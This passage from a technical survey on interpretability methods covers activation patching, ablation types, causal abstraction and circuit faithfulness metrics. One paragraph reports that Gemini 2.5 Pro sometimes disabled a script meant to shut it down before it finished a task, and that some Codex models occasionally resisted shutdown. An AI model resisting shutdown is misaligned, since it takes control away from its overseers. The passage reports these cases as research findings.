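Some linear algebra shows why the requirements differ. Let $z$ be the vector of true variables, and suppose that the analyst has recovered $\hat z = Az + c$, where the invertible matrix $A$ and the shift $c$ are unknown. A linear classifier on the true variables computes $w^{\top}z + b$ and looks at the sign. The same number is available from the recovered variables:

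$$w^{\top}z + b = (A^{-\top}w)^{\top}\hat z + b', \qquad b' = b - w^{\top}A^{-1}c.$$

Every classifier that uses the true variables therefore has an exact equivalent that uses the recovered ones, and the analyst can train this equivalent without knowing $A$.

An edit is less forgiving. Raising the recovered coordinate $\hat z_j$ by $\delta$ changes the true variables by $\delta A^{-1}e_j$, where $e_j$ is the vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. With two variables and

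$$\hat z_1 = z_1 + z_2, \qquad \hat z_2 = z_1 - z_2,$$

raising $\hat z_1$ by 1 raises both $z_1$ and $z_2$ by one half. If the variables are two aspects of politeness, such as formal wording and expressions of thanks, this edit still makes the text more polite. If they encode a landmark's location and its architect, an attempt to correct the location will also change what the network says about the architect.

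When $A$ mixes variables only within blocks, so does its inverse, and an edit to one block leaves the other concepts alone.

The algebra shows what each class permits in principle, but Joshi and colleagues say it is still an open question which classes are enough in practice for reliable steering or editing. The Sonnet experiment suggests that a researcher can sometimes steer with even less, because computing a vector from two prompts does not require dividing the activations into concepts, though it leaves the researcher uncertain about what else the vector contains.

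### Comparing interpretations without stating them

If variables are only coordinates, we should be able to test whether two networks work the same way before agreeing on a description of either. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose such a test in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

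Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so the researchers generate some. They make variants of each network by altering components that earlier experiments found to be irrelevant to the task, which should change the network's activations but not its algorithm. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one variant's activations into another's.

If the two networks share an interpretation, a variant of the first should resemble another variant of the first no more closely than it resembles a variant of the second. Let $p_1$ be the share of trials in which the first network's variants are at least as similar to each other, and let $p_2$ be the corresponding share for the second network. The score, which they call congruity, is

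$$1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|.$$

It is 1 if both shares are one half and 0 if each network's variants always resemble each other more.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

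They then tested indirect object identification, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in the same family also share an architecture and similar training, which could make their activations alike for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The experiment with hand-written algorithms is better evidence because the researchers knew the right answer.

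Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. GPT-2's prediction of the next word and its identification of parts of speech had a congruity of 0.48, slightly higher than that between different sorting algorithms, perhaps partly because one network was doing both tasks.

Sun and Toneva also proved a bound, which in simplified form is

$$d_{\text{interp}} \leq \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error terms}.$$

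Here $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the distance between the two sets of implementations, $d_{\text{repr}}$ measures how much the networks' activations differ after the best linear translation, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how widely the implementations of each interpretation vary. Similar activations guarantee similar interpretations only if $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are small. Sutter and colleagues prove that almost any network implements any algorithm if alignment maps are unrestricted. In that case, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ become as large as possible and the bound guarantees nothing.

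So the analyst must still choose a level of abstraction and a class of alignment maps, and find the components that don't matter. The analyst can then use the test to transfer an analysis from a small model to a large one, but not to choose between two interpretations that both fit the small model.

### When success on a proxy carries over

Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that identifiability becomes a problem again whenever researchers use a proxy task to draw conclusions about anything else. Success on the proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal.

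Let $P$ be the set of explanations that succeed on the proxy and $T$ the set that would succeed on the target. Success on the proxy guarantees success on the target only if $P$ is contained in $T$. This is an identifiability condition, since it requires all the explanations that fit the evidence to share a property, success on the target. But it doesn't require a unique explanation. $P$ can have thousands of members as long as they all succeed on the target, and even a sole member may fail there.

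Nanda and colleagues already accept much of this. They warn that a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception, and they advise researchers to test on other kinds of input. Joshi and colleagues would also identify which assumption failed. They attribute the poor performance of sparse-feature classifiers on new inputs to training data that did not determine which features should generalise. This is plausible, but it explains a failure that researchers had already observed, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that predicting such failures in advance remains future work.

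Asking fewer questions doesn't solve the pragmatist's problem either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that if some explanation answers every question perfectly, removing questions can only add to the set of perfect explanations. In the digits example, an analyst who asks only about the swap from $(4, 5, 6)$ into $(1, 2, 3)$ can safely use either hypothesis, $x + y$ or $y + z$, but only for that swap.

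The reply is weak when the proxy is itself what we want to measure. A company that wants to filter the requests it receives today can measure its filter's error rate on a random sample of them. It doesn't need a theory of the network's variables until the requests change, though it should still compare the filter with simple baselines and report the uncertainty. The reply also doesn't count against exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

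It matters most for Nanda and colleagues' work, because they study current models to prepare for future ones. One of their own cases shows the difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and when the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

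The explanation was good enough for Gemini but did not fully apply to other models. Identifying Gemini's variables uniquely would not by itself have made it fully apply to them, because another network may have different variables.

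## What an edit to activation coordinates does to the underlying variables

Anyone who presents an activation patch as evidence about a latent variable has to know what the patch did to that variable, though people who patch only to control a network may not care. Overwriting an activation is a hard intervention on that activation, but it may not be a hard intervention on any latent variable, as an example with two activations shows.

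### A patch in rotated coordinates

Suppose that a layer's two activations encode the latents $c_1$ and $c_2$ as

$$a_1 = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Inverting these formulas recovers the latents, giving $c_1 = (a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $c_2 = (a_2 - a_1)/\sqrt 2$. For example, a base input with latents $(3, 1)$ and a source input with latents $(-1, 1)$ differ only in $c_1$.

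| State | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $c_1$ | $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3 | 1 |
| Source | −1.41 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Base with $a_1$ from the source | −1.41 | 2.83 | 1 | 3 |
| Base with $c_1$ from the source | −1.41 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Patching $a_1$ moves $c_1$ only halfway to its source value and raises $c_2$ from 1 to 3, although both inputs had $c_2 = 1$. This happens because $a_1$ encodes the difference between the latents and $a_2$ encodes their sum. The patch changes the difference from 2 to −2 but leaves the sum at 4, so the latents become $(c_1, c_2) = (1, 3)$.

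A researcher who saw only the output could draw several wrong conclusions. If later layers output $c_2$, both inputs give 1 but the patched run gives 3. If they output $c_1 + c_2$, the base gives 4, the source gives 0, and the patched run still gives 4, so $a_1$ seems unrelated to the difference between the inputs.

To swap $c_1$ alone, we have to patch along the direction $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt 2$:

$$h' = h_b + u\,u^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

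The difference $h_s - h_b$ is $(-2.83, -2.83)$, and its component along $u$ is −4. Adding $-4u$ to the base activations gives $(-1.41, 0)$, which decodes to the latents $(-1, 1)$.

For this pair, copying both activations would have worked just as well, because the inputs have the same $c_2$. If the source instead had latents $(-1, 5)$, patching along $u$ would still give $(-1, 1)$, but copying both activations would give $(-1, 5)$.

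As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out, patching a single neuron is the same as patching the subspace along that neuron's axis. In the example, patching $a_1$ means choosing the direction $(1, 0)$, which is the wrong direction for $c_1$.

### Translating an edit

Let $T$ be the function that converts activations into latents, and let $I$ be an edit to the activations. To find what the edit does to the latents, convert them into activations, make the edit, and convert back:

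$$I^{T} = T \circ I \circ T^{-1}.$$

In the example, setting $a_1$ to a constant $k$ changes the latents to

$$c_1' = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \sqrt 2\,k}{2}, \qquad c_2' = \frac{c_1 + c_2 - \sqrt 2\,k}{2}.$$

Both latents change, and their new values depend on their old ones. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) correctly classifies setting a neuron to zero as a hard intervention on a coordinate, but setting $k = 0$ in the formulas shows that this edit also mixes the latents.

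The rule also works in the other direction. Setting $c_1$ to $k$ changes the activations to

$$a_1' = \frac{k}{\sqrt 2} + \frac{a_1 - a_2}{2}, \qquad a_2' = \frac{k}{\sqrt 2} + \frac{a_2 - a_1}{2}.$$

A hard intervention on the latent therefore edits both activations, and the edit depends on their current values. Geiger and colleagues first described such edits as soft interventions on a group of neurons. In their later theory, they argue that ordinary hard and soft interventions cannot isolate a variable spread over several neurons, because these interventions discard the old mechanism. They define a broader kind of edit, the interventional, which takes the old mechanism and returns a new one. They prove that, for any invertible change of variables, the translated edit has exactly the same effect as the original hard intervention.

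The simplest example uses the digits of a whole number. Changing the tens digit of 472 to 9 gives 492. We can't do this by replacing the whole number with a constant, since the result must keep the 4 and the 2. Yet the digits behave like separate variables, because we can edit two different digits in either order with the same result, and a second edit to the same digit overrides the first.

These two properties characterise hard interventions, and we can use them to test whether edits belong to different sets of variables. If we start again from the latents $(3, 1)$, setting $c_1$ to −1 and then $a_1$ to −1.41 gives $(-1, 1)$, but making the same edits in the opposite order gives $(-1, 3)$. So $c_1$ and $a_1$ can't be separate variables of the same model. Edits to $a_1$ and $a_2$ pass the test, but so do edits to $c_1$ and $c_2$, so we can't use it to choose between the two pairs.

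Rotation is only one way for an edit to go wrong. The following table shows what happens when we set $a_1$ to $k$ under three other encodings:

| Encoding | New $c_1$ | New $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1 = c_1$, $a_2 = c_2$ | $k$ | Unchanged |
| $a_1 = c_1 + c_2$, $a_2 = c_2$ | $k - c_2$ | Unchanged |
| $a_1 = c_1$, $a_2 = c_1 + c_2$ | $k$ | $c_2 + c_1 - k$ |

The last case is the most deceptive. The activation $a_1$ equals $c_1$ on every input, so a probe would find a perfect match, and the edit does give $c_1$ the intended value. But $a_2$ also depends on $c_1$. If it stays fixed while $c_1$ changes, $c_2$ has to change as well. With a linear encoding and as many activations as latents, overwriting an activation is a hard intervention on one latent only if the activation depends on no other latent and no other activation depends on that latent. (When this fails, a set of edits may still be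 informative if the network has extra structure, such as low rank.)

Experiments on language models suggest that this difference between reading and editing matters. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and used sparse autoencoders to look for these concepts in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was usually spread over several features. Steering the feature that best matched a concept often changed other concepts too.

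The edits to different features hardly interacted, but the features still weren't selective. The experiment doesn't show whether the lack of selectivity came from the encoding, as in the table, or from how later layers used the edited activations.

### Editing whole blocks

If we can't separate the latents within a group of activations, it is safer to edit the whole group. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) call such a group a block. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, they work out when editing the whole block is guaranteed to be safe by asking which changes of coordinates preserve its causal meaning.

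They first show how a change of coordinates can destroy the link between variables and blocks. Take two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and describe them with the coordinates

$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2,$$

where $\oplus$ is exclusive or. Setting $x_1$ to 0 makes $y_1$ equal to $0 \oplus x_2$, which is $y_2$. In the new coordinates, the edit therefore copies $y_2$ into $y_1$ instead of writing a constant.

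The new coordinates also can't hold the original bits in separate blocks, because recovering $x_1 = y_1 \oplus y_2$ requires both coordinates and recovering $x_2$ also requires $y_2$. The translated edits still predict every outcome correctly.

The theorem starts from a fixed division of the coordinates into blocks and considers every causal abstraction that assigns one high-level variable to each block. A change of coordinates $T$ preserves all of these abstractions if and only if it has the form

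$$T = \sigma \circ D,$$

where $D$ makes any invertible change within each block and $\sigma$ reorders the coordinates. The blocks keep their members when the coordinates move, and no larger class of changes offers the same guarantee.

One half of the proof is straightforward. If a block holds an object's horizontal and vertical position, for instance, we can rotate or bend those two coordinates, and moving the object to a given place still means writing a fixed pair of numbers into the block. For the other half, Zaghw and colleagues consider the most detailed abstraction, in which each high-level variable records the complete value of its block. If a change of coordinates preserves this abstraction, each old block must be computable from one new block alone, so the change cannot have mixed the blocks.

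This makes the whole block the stable unit to edit, while the coordinates inside it have no fixed causal meaning. If we treat $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the rotated example as one block, copying both from the source gives the source's latents however we rotate the coordinates. But such a patch can't show whether $c_1$ or $c_2$ was responsible for a change in the output. The patch on the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small has the same limitation because it replaces the position and token signals together.

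The guarantee covers every abstraction built on the blocks, so a change that violates the rule breaks at least one of them, but a particular abstraction may still hold. Suppose four bits form the blocks $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_3, x_4\}$, and the high-level variables are $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $x_3 \oplus x_4$. Replacing $x_1$ with $x_1 \oplus x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_2 \oplus x_3$ mixes the blocks. However, it flips either both bits of the first block or neither, so the first high-level variable is unchanged. An edit that sets the first block to $(1, 0)$ in the old coordinates writes $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ in the new ones, depending on $x_3$, and the high-level variable is 1 in both cases. A researcher who cares about only one high-level model may therefore tolerate more ambiguity than the theorem allows.

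Editing a block also requires choosing among the many values that can stand for the same high-level value, since the high-level model doesn't determine which one to use. In a small experiment, Zaghw and colleagues chose the value closest to the block's current value. They trained autoencoders on artificial data with two concepts, translated an instruction to change one concept into a block edit in a reference model, and transferred the edit to other models.

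Four of the ten other autoencoders reconstructed the data accurately enough to include. In those four, the squared error of the edited outputs was at most 1.2% of the variance in the correct outputs. This was a favourable test, since the autoencoders had the same additive structure as the data and the researchers used labelled examples to match blocks to concepts. The theorem assumes the right blocks are already known and does not address how to find them in a language model.

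### What counts as an intervention on a variable

We can use the translation rule to work out what an edit does to the latents once we know what they are. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) similarly starts from some way of dividing a system into variables and a suitable notion of intervention on them. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how this starting point can make a causal claim impossible to refute.

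In the opening dialogue, Omar has measured two quantities, $A$ and $B$, and Sofia is sure that $A$ causes $B$. She predicts that if he sets $B$ to 5, the distribution of $A$ will stay the same. Omar does something that makes $B$ equal to 5, but $A$ becomes 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $A$ as well. When a later attempt leaves $A$ unchanged, she takes it as proof that she was right.

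Someone who believed that $B$ causes $A$ could use the same defence. Given Omar's data, that model predicts that $A$ will average 2.5 when he sets $B$ to 5, so its supporter could dismiss the successful attempt as the one that disturbed $A$. If an action counts as an intervention only when it produces the predicted result, every causal model that fits the ordinary data passes every test.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this circularity follows from four reasonable-sounding rules, at least for actions that have some effect:

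- An action that produces the result predicted for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- One action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- An action that creates a dependence the causal graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

To make refutation possible, we have to drop at least one of the rules. For example, we could drop the second and count any action that gives $B$ the right new distribution as an intervention on $B$, provided that it respects the graph. Omar's attempt with $A = 1$ would then refute Sofia's model. This is strict, since the attempt would count against the model even if Omar really did disturb $A$.

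Some variables fail under a strict rule because they combine causes with different effects. In a simplified example from Jørgensen and colleagues, a heart disease score depends on two kinds of cholesterol:

$$\text{score} = 2\,\text{LDL} - \text{HDL} + \text{noise}.$$

In the ordinary data, the score rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of total cholesterol. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease predicts the same rise after an intervention. But raising LDL by one unit raises the score by 2, and raising HDL by one unit lowers it by 1. Both changes raise total cholesterol by one unit, so the effect of total cholesterol on the score depends on how we change it.

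The activation $a_2$ in the rotated example also encodes a sum. Overwriting it has a definite effect because $a_1$ keeps the difference between the latents fixed. That effect depends on the chosen coordinates, since another edit could produce the same sum with different latents.

### Why identifying the variables is not enough

One might hope that the theorems of causal representation learning avoid this problem, since they identify the latents before anyone uses them to make predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues give a counterexample with two latents, $A$ and $B$, where $A$ causes $B$. Each has variance 1, and there are three possible actions:

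| Condition | Mean of $A$ | Mean of $B$ | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First action | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second action | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third action | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first action is a perfect intervention on $A$, and $B$ changes only because $A$ causes it. The second is a perfect intervention on $B$. An analyst who sees a linear mixture of the latents with no action and under each of these two actions can use the theorem of Squires and colleagues to identify $A$ and $B$ up to order and scale.

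The third action gives $A$ the same distribution as the first action did, so under the strict rule it counts as the same intervention on $A$. The recovered model predicts that $B$ will average 0.5, but $B$ averages 1. The analyst's prediction is wrong even though the latents and causal graph are correct, because the third action also changes $B$ directly.

The theorem is sound, since it guarantees only that the latents can be recovered from the environments the analyst has seen. To predict the effects of further actions, the analyst needs an assumption about those actions too. For example, if every possible action changes the mechanism of only one latent, the recovered model's predictions hold under the strict rule.

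Editing one activation coordinate can easily change more than one underlying variable. If $a_1 = c_1$ and $a_2 = c_1 + c_2$, overwriting $a_1$ alone gives $c_1$ the intended value but also changes $c_2$, because $c_2 = a_2 - a_1$. A researcher who checked only $c_1$ would count the edit as an intervention on $c_1$ alone and might blame the high-level model for the resulting error.

Jørgensen and colleagues exempt neural networks from their worry, but only at the level of neurons, where what counts as an intervention is not in dispute. The problem returns for latent variables, because if a swap fails, a defender of the high-level model can always say that the edit missed the variable and propose another alignment map. Sutter and colleagues proved that a map that rescues the model almost always exists if the maps are unrestricted.

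The defender may be right, as in the rotated example, where patching $a_1$ misses $c_1$ and patching along $u$ fixes the problem. Researchers can keep this reply from becoming Sofia's by choosing the alignment map first and then counting every later swap through it as an intervention on the variable, whatever the network does. Distributed alignment search meets this condition when researchers freeze the rotation before testing it on new inputs.

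## Zero, mean, resample and additive edits compared with hard, soft and shift interventions

Before they have an alignment map, researchers usually edit whole activations or components. They classify these edits by the value each one writes, whereas causal inference classifies interventions by what they do to a variable's mechanism. The two classifications match well for a single activation, but for latent variables, only additive edits reliably remain the same type of intervention.

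### What each edit does to one activation

Let $a_j(x)$ be an activation's value on the input $x$.

| Edit | New value | Type of intervention on the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | Hard, fixed value |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}[a_j(X)]$, the average over a dataset | Hard, fixed value |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that changes the output least on average | Hard, fixed value |
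| Resample ablation | $a_j(x')$, where $x'$ is a random input independent of $x$ | Hard, random value |
| Adding a vector | $a_j(x) + \delta$ | Shift |
| Adding noise | $a_j(x) + \varepsilon$ | Shift by a random amount |
| Scaling | $s\,a_j(x)$ | Soft |

Scaling is soft because the activation still depends on its causes, only more or less strongly. At $s = 0$ it becomes zero ablation.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first four edits total ablations because the new value carries no information about $x$. Adding noise and swapping in a value from an input chosen to resemble $x$ are partial ablations, because the new value still carries some information about $x$.

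### The same edits on the latents

Suppose the activations are a linear mixture of the latents, $a = Mc$, with $M$ invertible. If an edit changes $a_j$ by $\Delta$, the latents change by $\Delta\,g$, where $g$ is the $j$-th column of $M^{-1}$. All edits to $a_j$ therefore move the latents along the same line and differ only in how far:

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = \delta, \qquad \Delta_{\text{overwrite}} = k - a_j, \qquad \Delta_{\text{scale}} = (s-1)\,a_j.$$

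Only the first is the same for every input.

In the rotated example, $a_1 = (c_1 - c_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $a_2 = (c_1 + c_2)/\sqrt 2$, so $g = (1, -1)/\sqrt 2$ for $a_1$. Any edit to $a_1$ raises one latent by as much as it lowers the other. The table shows the resulting latents for two base inputs, assuming that the latents average $(2, 1)$ over the dataset and that the resampled value comes from a source with latents $(-1, 1)$.

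| Edit to $a_1$ | Base with latents $(3, 1)$ | Base with latents $(1, 4)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | $(2, 2)$ | $(2.5, 2.5)$ |
| Set to the mean | $(2.5, 1.5)$ | $(3, 2)$ |
| Resample | $(1, 3)$ | $(1.5, 3.5)$ |
| Add $\sqrt 2$ | $(4, 0)$ | $(2, 3)$ |
| Double | $(4, 0)$ | $(-0.5, 5.5)$ |

Adding $\sqrt 2$ raises $c_1$ by 1 and lowers $c_2$ by 1 for both inputs, so it is a constant shift of two latents. Doubling has the same effect on the first input but moves the second input's latents in the opposite direction. We therefore can't tell from a single run which type of intervention an edit is.

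Zeroing $a_1$ sets both latents to their average, $(c_1 + c_2)/2$. If the latents were independent before the edit, they are now perfectly correlated. A hard intervention on $c_1$ would instead have removed dependence by cutting $c_1$ off from its causes. Zeroing looks more like a soft intervention on both latents, though imperfectly. Buchholz and colleagues, for example, let an intervention change or remove the influence of a variable's parents but not add new parents. After zeroing, $c_1$ depends on the old value of $c_2$ even if $c_2$ was not its parent.

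We can also use an additive edit to shift $c_1$ without changing $c_2$, by adding a multiple of $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ to the activations. This requires knowing only the direction in which the network writes $c_1$. To overwrite $c_1$, we must also read its current value, and the direction for reading it generally differs from the direction for writing it when the mixing is not a rotation.

### Checking the edits against the proofs

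Setting $a_1$ to a constant $k$ puts every edited state on the line $c_1 - c_2 = \sqrt 2\,k$. These states have no density in the plane, so the proofs that compare log-densities don't apply. Some proofs for linear or polynomial mixing cover fixed values, but they assume that the intervention fixed a latent variable.

Suppose that assumption is wrong, and we give the method in *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* one dataset in which we zeroed $a_1$ and another in which we zeroed $a_2$. In each dataset one activation is constant, but both latents vary. The method looks for the representation in which the fewest coordinates vary, so it would return $a_1$ and $a_2$, which we already knew were the variables we intervened on.

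Resampling avoids the problem with densities because it keeps the edited activation's own distribution and changes only its relation to the other activations. If $a_1$ was independent of $a_2$, the edited dataset has the same distribution as the original, even though nearly every run has changed. The theorems assume that each intervention changes a distribution, so such a dataset would not meet their conditions.

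A further mismatch remains even when each latent has an activation of its own. Suppose $V_1$ has variance 1 and causes $V_2 = V_1 + \varepsilon$, where the noise also has variance 1. Their covariance is 1. Now give one of them a fresh random value with the same distribution as before:

| Variable that gets a fresh value | Covariance after a true intervention | Covariance after editing a layer that holds both |
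|---|---|---|
| $V_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $V_2$ | 0 | 0 |

After a true intervention on $V_1$, the mechanism of $V_2$ runs again and $V_2$ responds to the new value. But if the network has already computed both variables by the layer we edit, $V_2$ keeps its old value. Editing $V_1$ and editing $V_2$ then produce datasets with the same distribution, so the data can't show which variable is the cause. The proof by Squires and colleagues starts from an intervention that changes the inverse covariance matrix by a matrix of rank 1. Here both edits change it by a matrix of rank 2, so an analyst following the proof would have no intervention to start from. For $V_2$ to respond, we have to edit $V_1$ before the network computes $V_2$ and then look at a later layer.

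Additive edits have the same problem. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a shift intervention, adding 1 to $V_1$ also raised $V_2$ by 1. But adding 1 to $V_1$ inside the layer does not change $V_2$. In the causal model, this edit is equivalent to shifting $V_1$ by 1 and the noise of $V_2$ by $-1$, so it has two targets.

Constant shifts also leave all covariances unchanged, so they provide no information for the linear proof. Buchholz and colleagues count a shift of a variable with parents as a pure noise intervention, a type that cannot determine the causal graph by itself. Constant shifts are therefore among the least informative edits for these proofs, even though they translate best into latent terms.

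Scaling works better if the activation is itself a latent with parents and has no descendants in the same layer. Multiplying $V_2 = aV_1 + \sigma\varepsilon$ by $s$ changes both the coefficient and the noise, which is the kind of soft intervention that works in the linear proof. If the activation is a mixture of latents, scaling it changes several of them at once.

The closest theory for such cases is probably in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024), which allows hard and soft interventions on unknown sets of latents under linear mixing, but also requires each target's new mechanism to depend only on that target's parents. Overwriting or scaling a mixed activation usually violates this condition.

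### What an ablation is supposed to measure

Most people who ablate a component want to measure how much it matters rather than identify latents. The type of ablation affects this measurement too.

Suppose the network in the rotated example outputs $c_1$, and the latents are independent with variance 1 and means 2 and 1. When we ablate $a_1$, the mean squared change in the output is 0.5 for mean ablation, 0.75 for zero ablation and 1 for resampling. The mean is also the optimal constant here. Zero ablation does worse because the mean of $a_1$ is not zero, and resampling gives twice the error of mean ablation because the replacement varies as much as the value it replaces.

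Li and Janson use two terms for this difference. Deletion is the harm from losing information about the input. Spoofing is the harm from inserting misleading information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or combine signals that contradict each other. Every total ablation deletes all the information in the component, so if one does less damage than another, the difference must be spoofing. They therefore propose replacing the component with the constant

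$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(X), M(X))\big],$$

where $M_a$ is the network with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its output is from the original.

No total ablation does less damage than optimal ablation, which replaces a component's value with the constant $a^*$. If the replacement is drawn at random, independently of the input, its expected damage is a weighted average of the damage done by each possible value, and none of those values does less damage than $a^*$. For the median component of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. By this measure, most of the damage that researchers had attributed to losing a component came from the replacement value.

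The opposing argument comes from *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing hypotheses about which parts of a network matter. It replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on another random input and checks whether the network still performs as well. Under a hypothesis that an activation matters only through some feature, the replacement must come from an input with the same value of that feature. The inputs to each part of the network then have the same joint distribution as usual.

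*Causal scrubbing* objects that zero and mean ablation can take the network away from its normal activations, change its performance unpredictably, and remove variation the network relies on. To illustrate the last objection, suppose a network normally uses modules $M_1$ and $M_2$, but has learned to use $M_3$ when $M_2$ is off because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Zeroing $M_2$ does little harm, so $M_2$ appears irrelevant. Resampling $M_2$ does much more harm, because the network still relies on it and receives the wrong signal.

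Optimal ablation would also make $M_2$ appear irrelevant, since by definition it does no more damage than zero ablation. This correctly answers Li and Janson's question of how well the network could do without $M_2$. But to test a claim about the network's mechanism, we need to know whether the network uses $M_2$ in a normal run, and optimal ablation would wrongly suggest that it doesn't.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives practical reasons for testing circuits with mean ablation. In early experiments, even some of causal scrubbing's requirements were much harder to satisfy. Activation patching made good scores easier to get, but the resulting circuits were less complete and less satisfying.

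### When the type of ablation changes the conclusion

To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the behaviour remains. They call the result faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a common formula,

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]},$$

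where $m$ is a measure of performance, $M$ is the full network, $C$ is the network with only the circuit intact and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. The ablation affects the score twice, through $m(C)$ and through the baseline $m(\varnothing)$.

A circuit's faithfulness score can depend heavily on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for indirect object identification, which recovered 87% of the logit difference in the original test with mean ablation. When Miller and colleagues changed the replacement value, ablated connections instead of whole components, or ablated every position in the text, some scores fell below 0% and others rose above 100%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific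 positions, had a median well over 100%. Li and Janson found a similar dependence when they searched for better circuits of the same size or smaller. With optimal ablation, the best one did 29% less damage than the original circuit, but with other ablations the improvement was 84–85%.

Miller and colleagues also explain how two ablations can correctly identify different circuits. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One attention head uses each character's position. This information is the same for every input, so resampling leaves it intact and the connection that supplies it is not part of the circuit, whereas zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the connection part of the circuit. An earlier benchmark had taken the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer but tested three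 search methods based on resampling. None of them fully recovered that circuit, but all three recovered the resampling circuit perfectly.

The choice of ablation therefore partly determines which task the circuit explains. A circuit found by resampling activations between sentences about two people explains how the network predicts which name comes next, but not how it predicts that the next word should be a name.

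Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found the same sensitivity in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) replaced activations with values from a corrupted prompt to find circuits that complete Python code documentation. Under mean ablation instead, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), whether circuits seemed specialised also depended on the type of ablation. Under resampling, circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on the range of inputs the researchers had extracted them from. The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and under zero ablation it disappeared and reversed in two models. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations, not from real specialisation. The reversal is better evidence for this than the lack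 of significance under mean ablation, because the circuits' shared core had almost no accuracy under mean ablation in the larger models, which makes the comparison difficult.

High faithfulness under zero ablation can also come from redundancy. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a comparison set of attention heads preserved Llama-3B's performance well when the researchers zeroed all other heads, but removing that set did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. Apparently, either other heads could perform the same function or zeroing them had removed some interference.

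The type of ablation doesn't always change the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that is given sums whose answers are all one too high and learns to add one to its own answers. When the researchers ablated the heads responsible, the model went back to ordinary addition whether they used zeros, means or values specific to each example. This agreement makes the result more convincing.

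Researchers now often run such checks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value for a network, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how effects change when the same heads are removed or patched in either direction. Comparing ablations seems better than looking for a single correct one, since their differences can be informative. For example, if zeroing a component does harm but resampling it doesn't, the component may supply something that is the same for every input.

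### Self-repair

Later layers can respond to an edit, whatever value it writes. Suppose component A raises the score of the right answer by 1, and a later component B lowers it by 0.8 in response to A. Removing A lowers the score by only 0.2. This is expected of a hard intervention, which lets the variable's descendants respond, so A's total effect of 0.2 differs from its direct effect of 1. But a researcher who measures importance by total effect will underestimate A.

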